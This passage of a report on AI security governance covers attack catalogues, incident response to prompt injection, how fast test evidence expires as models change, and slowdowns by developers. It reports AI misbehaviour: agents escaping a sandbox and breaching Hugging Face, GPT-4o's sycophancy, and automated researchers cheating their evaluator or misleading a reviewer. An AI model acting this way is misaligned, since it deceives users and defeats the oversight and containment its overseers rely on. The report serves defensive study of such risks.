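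*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), published by the networking company Cisco, lists 19 attacker goals, 40 attack techniques and 112 more specific variants. Testers can use the list to find attacks they haven't tried. The hotel company's testers, for instance, might see that they had tried hidden instructions in emails but had never tampered with the messages between their two agents. The list doesn't show which control to choose. Cisco also compares its framework with several others on seven criteria, and only Cisco's gets a full "yes" on all seven. Cisco chose the criteria and gave the ratings, so the comparison mainly shows what Cisco wanted to cover.

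In all of these catalogues, the threats are better supported by evidence than the controls. Researchers and attackers have repeatedly shown that prompt injection works. There is much less evidence on how much a given control reduces the damage in an ordinary company. The experiments with CaMeL are unusual in measuring both the protection and its drawbacks.

### What CSET found when it organised the guidance

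In April 2026, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a guide intended to make such material usable. It builds on the centre's earlier report, which condensed the recommendations in existing documents. Besides the conflicts and missing detail mentioned earlier, Crichton and colleagues list three problems with existing guidance: there are too many documents, the language is often hard to understand, and many frameworks give the same advice for every use.

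The guide breaks the condensed recommendations into 814 pairs of an action and a subject, such as "develop strategy", and merges those that overlap. By its final count, this produced 238 steps with 817 detailed recommendations. For each step, the guide also names the teams that should probably be involved, such as legal, privacy or purchasing. This helps with the accountability gap, since steps are unlikely to be carried out if nobody is responsible for them.

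Crichton and colleagues explain that the guide's 1,225 references show readers how to carry out its recommendations and aren't meant as evidence for them. A company can trace a step back to the original documents that recommended it, but it still won't know whether the step works, because several documents may have copied the same untested advice from one another.

The guide is also still general. It gives the same steps for a hospital as for a hotel company, and leaves adapting them to particular sectors for later work.

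### What deployers do in practice

There is much less good evidence about what companies do than about what they should do. Chang and colleagues cite Cisco's own research, in which only 29 percent of companies said they were fully equipped against AI threats and 33 percent had a formal plan to guide employees in adopting AI. The report gives these figures without a sample size or method. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared. The 29 percent figure also measures confidence more than security, because a security manager who knows how agents fail might be less likely to say yes than one who has never tested an agent.

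Studies of products in use are more informative. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites a large study of live deployments, which found that indirect prompt injection was widespread and that browser extensions and document-processing systems lacked basic barriers between outside text and the model. Those barriers are among the simplest measures in the research, so their absence suggests that a shortage of good ideas isn't the only problem. But a study of products can't show how many banks or hospitals have added their own protections.

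To find that out, researchers would need to sample organisations and look at their agents' permissions, approval records and test results. Few companies would volunteer, and those that did would probably be the better-protected ones. An insurer or regulator that can ask for such records would get a more representative sample.

### Is ordinary security discipline enough?

Crichton and colleagues describe AI models as "software systems at their core" and advise companies to use their existing security processes wherever possible. The payment agent supports this view, because most of its protection comes from narrow permissions, a second approver and a spending limit. Any competent security or finance department already knows how to manage these. A company that delays them until it has AI-specific controls is needlessly exposed.

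The Coalition for Secure AI says that familiar incident response processes depend on software behaving predictably. After an ordinary break-in, staff can disconnect the infected computer or block the attacker's address. A prompt injection attack arrives as normal text through a channel the company needs, so staff may have to slow or filter the model's output instead, while saving its inputs and answers as evidence. They then have to work out which decisions the attacker influenced. Comparing files can't confirm that the system is clean, because the attack may not have changed any. Even the supplier's helpdesk may not recognise "inconsistent outputs" as a security problem.

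This reply is convincing about detecting attacks and recovering from them, but less so about preventing damage. When an agent can cause harm only through an action, such as a payment, the company can limit the action without understanding the model. The case for ordinary discipline is weakest when the answer itself does the harm. Suppose a hospital's assistant summarises a patient's record and leaves out an allergy. It has exceeded no permission, no attacker was involved, and the log looks normal. The hospital can have a doctor check each summary against the full record, but then the assistant saves little time. Otherwise, the hospital has to test the assistant on its own records to find out how often the summaries leave out something important, and the result applies only to the version of the model it tested.

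## How long evidence stays valid when models change

A hospital that has measured how often its AI assistant leaves out an allergy can rely on that figure only while the test conditions hold. Those conditions can change when the supplier updates the model or hospital staff add a tool. They can also change when attackers learn something new, even if the system stays the same.

### What can change under a test result

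| What changes | Example from the hotel assistant | Evidence that weakens most | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | The supplier replaces the model with its successor | Attack success rates, refusal rates, probes trained on the old model's activations | Inspection of the approval button's code |
| Further training under the same name | The supplier makes the model friendlier | The same tests, but the company may not know that it should repeat them | The same inspection |
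| System instructions (standing text placed before every conversation) | A manager adds "keep answers short" | Tests of refusals, tone and omissions | Most tests of what the model knows |
| Tools and permissions | The assistant can now send calendar invitations | Estimates of the damage that a fooled assistant can do | Tests of the model without tools |
| Surrounding software | Engineers rewrite the email tool | Code inspections, and records showing that a control operates | Tests of the model alone |
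| Users | Business travellers replace holidaymakers | False-alarm rates, and trials of how carefully people read approval requests | Code inspections |
| Attackers | Somebody publishes a page that works | Success rates measured with older attacks | Limits that don't depend on the model, such as a bank's daily maximum |

ChatGPT's system instructions were part of the set-up that made OpenAI's models much less dangerous in the company's experiments after the July break-in, so a tester who leaves them out may be testing a very different system. The way people use a system can change just as much. By spring 2025, many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier, so a test set built from the previous year's conversations would have contained too little of it.

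### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

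OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch in unusual detail.

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None of them measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests that can block a launch | No objection | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
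| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | OpenAI measured approval and use, which flattery can raise |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |
| Sycophancy test | None in the launch process | Related research hadn't yet become part of that process |

The user trial was a particularly weak check on this update because it relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, a test that measures approval will count the flattery as an improvement.

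OpenAI had also tested the parts of the update separately, but the results didn't hold for the combination. Changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data each looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The company's published description of how models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had researchers working on emotional reliance. But it had no test that connected either the rule or the research to the decision to launch. Afterwards, it added sycophancy tests to the process and decided that problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality could block a launch, even without a precise measurement. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to try some versions with volunteers first.

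People outside OpenAI who relied on the model also had too little information about the update. OpenAI didn't announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and the release notes lacked detail. The name GPT-4o stayed the same through five major updates in about a year, or one every ten weeks, so a customer who recorded only the model's name would have had no reason to repeat a test. OpenAI has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

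### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, a new model took the lead 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A yearly audit cycle is therefore about seven times as long as the median lead. Other steps in turning research into rules take anywhere from less than seven weeks to more than twenty times that long.

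| Process | Time taken | Seven-week periods |
|---|---|---|
| Extending an existing monitor to all use of Astra with tools, after the July break-in | 18 days | 0.4 |
| Writing the US agencies' practices on agent incidents | 87 days | 1.8 |
| Building and introducing OpenAI's central system for stopping models | About 4 months | 2.5 |
| Writing the European Code of Practice | 40 weeks | 5.7 |
| Writing a typical ISO standard | About 3 years | 22 |

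NIST's control overlays still had no public draft after more than nine such periods.

The index exaggerates how often anything important changes. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score, however small, as a new lead. In June 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3, but the uncertainty range for each was more than ten points wide. If Epoch AI required a statistically significant difference, some of the 17 changes would disappear and several leads would last moderately longer.

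A control on one company's model also doesn't become invalid just because another company's model overtakes it. If the hotel assistant runs on a Claude model and OpenAI takes the lead, the assistant still has the same weights, tools and approval button. But attackers may use the new model to write better attacks, which is a reason to repeat the adaptive tests at some point, though not to discard every result.

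The supplier's releases are a better guide to when the hotel company's evidence goes out of date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 followed after gaps of ten, ten and six weeks. A company that always moved to the newest Opus model would have changed models three times in about six months. It couldn't commission a full audit each time, so it would have to know which conclusions needed new evidence.

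### Making evidence expire on purpose

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors write each conclusion with *validity conditions*, the assumptions that must still hold for it to apply. "The assistant resists prompt injection" has no conditions, so nobody can tell when it has stopped being true. If the auditor also names the model version, the instructions, the tools and the kind of attacker, later readers can check whether these have changed.

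The next step is to decide which events should trigger a retest. A new model or a serious incident obviously should. Other events depend on the claim being tested. A new calendar tool, for example, matters to a claim about data leaving the company but hardly at all to one about hallucinated hotel prices. OpenAI's capability thresholds also work as triggers. Someone has to be told when each event happens, so a deployer's contract should require its supplier to give notice of model changes. Otherwise, the deployer may not know to retest.

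Software can carry out part of the retest. In a *regression test*, engineers repeat an old test on a new version to check whether anything that used to work has broken. OpenAI did something similar with its monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the July agents through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI can replay the same recording whenever it changes the monitors.

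A set of 300 independent test cases will probably reveal a new fault that affects one case in a hundred, but has only a 26 percent chance of revealing one that affects one in a thousand. Adding cases won't reveal a fault that the tests don't measure. For example, GPT-4o's sycophantic update could have passed a million tests of coding and mathematics. Each failure that people find in use should therefore become a new test case.

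A deployer can also slow these changes by using a *fixed version*, a dated copy of the model that the supplier agrees not to alter. Test results then stay applicable for longer, and the deployer can choose when to upgrade. The deployer has to check that the supplier's filters are fixed too, because they can change while the weights stay the same. A fixed version also keeps the old model's weaknesses. For example, a company that stayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have kept its evidence valid, but its model would have been much easier to attack than the successor.

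*Continuous monitoring* covers the time between tests. When a model in training got onto the internet in September 2026, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI had needed about two days of user feedback to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. Monitoring shortens the time people rely on a wrong conclusion, but monitors need their own validity conditions, as the fall in monitorability with Astra showed.

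The last step is to let a finding lapse automatically once an important assumption fails, as Brundage and colleagues propose. The company would then have to produce new evidence to keep making the claim. In most organisations, a test result stands until somebody proves it wrong, and nobody is paid to try.

This can be expensive, and a product team facing an expiry date will be tempted to extend it. To guard against that, the company can decide in advance what happens when a conclusion lapses, for example that the assistant may draft messages but not send them. It can also give somebody outside the product team the power to grant extensions.

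How often something needs checking depends on how quickly it changes. Brundage and colleagues propose examining governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, reviewing major changes when they happen, and using software to monitor settings that can change at any hour. This makes a yearly audit more useful than one would expect from the seven-week figure, as long as the auditor doesn't present a test of last spring's model as a conclusion about the whole year.

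### A validity statement for the approval button

The hotel company's testers had tried 120 attacks. They obtained 45 invoices from a version of the assistant without the approval button, and none from the version with it unless the user approved. Suppose the company has also planted malicious messages in a trial with customers, who approved 5 percent of them. It might then write this statement, in which the dates and limits are invented:

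- **Conclusions:** (A) No email leaves without the customer's approval. (B) The model follows hidden instructions in about 38 percent of attacks. (C) Customers approve about 5 percent of the resulting messages. About 1.9 percent of attacks therefore succeed.
- **Conditions:** The model version of 12 January; version 9 of the instructions; browser and email tools only; no setting that approves messages automatically; on average, no more than five approval requests per customer per day.
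- **Short retest of B and C:** After any change to the model or the instructions.
- **Full retest:** After any change to the approval code, any new way to send data out, or a successful attack on the live product.
- **Expiry:** After 90 days, or seven days after a trigger if the retest isn't finished. New ways to send data stay off until their retest is complete. If a conclusion lapses, the assistant may only draft messages.

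In March, the supplier retires the January version and the company moves to a newer model. Conclusion A stands, because the approval code doesn't depend on the model. The testers repeat the other two trials and find that the new model follows only 10 percent of the attacks. But it also writes smoother messages, and customers now approve 20 percent of the malicious ones. The overall success rate is

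0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 percent,

so the company has a much more resistant model and about the same risk. A test of the model alone would have suggested a large improvement.

In April, engineers connect the assistant to customers' calendars. The model and the approval code have not changed, and still no email leaves without approval, but a calendar invitation can also carry an invoice number to an outside address. The new tool therefore triggers a full retest and stays off until the testers have finished.

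In May, the company signs a contract with a firm whose staff travel constantly. They get 25 approval requests a day, and the typical time spent on each request falls from six seconds to one. The model, code and tools are the same as in April, but the trial behind conclusion C involved people who saw a few requests a day and read them. The company will notice the change only if it counts requests and measures how long people spend on them. It can then repeat the trial with the new customers, or ask for approval less often by exempting messages to addresses the customer has already used.

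Maintaining such statements for every control would take a lot of work, so a small company might write them only for the few controls whose failure would harm it the most.

### Letting AI do the research

The short life of evidence would be less of a problem if AI could turn findings into working fixes within hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection.

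For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. In each round, a researcher proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The researchers could see each other's results and build on them. Each had to finish its paper before seeing a score, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

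The evaluator scored each method on a benchmark by the percentage it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The evaluator then combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is zero if a method makes no progress on any one of them. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 percent. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

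The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The methods the team selected for further tests kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all conversations with an automated auditor. When the team let the automated researchers optimise for only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over, which is a warning against writing a control around a single score.

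For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the automated methods, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and each automated figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it through luck. But an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so a developer could afford many more attempts.

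In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65 percent, using about 2,400 training examples over about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet 5 chose its examples using the same kind of automated audit that produced the scores, so this result is weaker evidence of general improvement than the tests on unseen benchmarks.

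People couldn't inspect every method the automated researchers used in detail, so Opus 4.8 also approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), a figure that includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. Most of the cheats resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer, and none of those reached the top three. The US agencies' advice to cross-check AI analysis with a model from another family would make sense here too.

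Chen and colleagues note that their automated researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They also cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which argues that automation is more dangerous where people can't easily judge the results, because mistakes can pass unnoticed. Finding out whether a model is hiding a dangerous goal is one such task. Research on sycophancy was easier to automate only because somebody had already built benchmarks for it. Automated researchers wouldn't have saved OpenAI's April 2025 launch unless somebody had first told them to measure sycophancy.

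Faster fixes also mean more retesting. Every successful method in the study produced new weights, so a developer that adopted one would have to repeat its other tests. AI can run many of those tests too, but it can't shorten a customer trial or the weeks an ISO member needs to consult its experts. AI also speeds up model development, which makes evidence go out of date sooner. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

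### Letting developers slow down

The other way to keep evidence valid for longer is to change models less often. OpenAI paused some work in the summer of 2026 and again in September, after incidents or warnings about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also announced a delay, but not in response to an incident or warning of this kind. On 30 November, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would postpone the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and for longer if its safety work wasn't satisfactory by then.

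La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model, staff may not use it for research into the next model's capabilities. The company moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model can develop its own successor without human involvement.

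These measures are better evidence of restraint than a pause after an accident, because nothing had forced the company to act. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is shorter than the median lead on Epoch AI's index. It is long enough to extend an existing monitor, though the US agencies needed about twice as long for their practices, and a typical ISO standard takes about three years to write.

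A single delay also does little against a faster pace. If a company works twice as fast as before and loses six weeks in a year, it still makes as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. (This treats METR's estimate for well-specified tasks as if it applied to everything, which probably overstates the effect.)

The delay did not stop releases either. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the same month, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to slow down but not stop, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. A deployer's evidence expires when the supplier changes the model the deployer uses, so starting work on a future model later does not immediately help the deployer.

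Rules that tie progress to evidence could help more than delays of a fixed length. Amodei proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. People Matters reports that OpenAI's leaders similarly want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold, with monitorability as the priority for the first one. The length of a delay would then depend on how long it takes to produce the evidence. OpenAI already accepts this trade-off to some extent, and says in its November account that its internal safety cases slow releases but increase its confidence in them. Each developer still decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough.

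### Controls that outlast a model

Many controls don't need new wording for each generation of models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists weak access controls, insecure software and underfunded maintenance among problems that have persisted for decades. It proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This duty would still apply when the model changes, because it depends on who controls the system.

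Logs also stay useful when models change. If a deployer records which version of a model took each action, an investigator can examine the records after the supplier has retired that version. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours works the same way for a model released next year. Legislators who start with access limits, logging and incident reports can therefore write rules now without predicting how models will develop, so the short life of test results is a poor reason to have no rules.

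None of these measures would have prevented the GPT-4o launch, because the model stayed within its permissions and its flattering answers would have looked like ordinary conversations in a log. Incident reporting might have helped, but only if someone had already defined excessive agreement as an incident.

Even for agents, an access rule can stay valid longer than the evidence that a particular system enforces it. The advice to give programs only the access they need was still sound after the July break-in, but OpenAI could no longer rely on its earlier tests of the sandbox. Tests of a sandbox lose value when the system inside it becomes better at finding flaws, even if the sandbox's code hasn't changed. Developers should therefore test the containment again before running a more capable model inside it.
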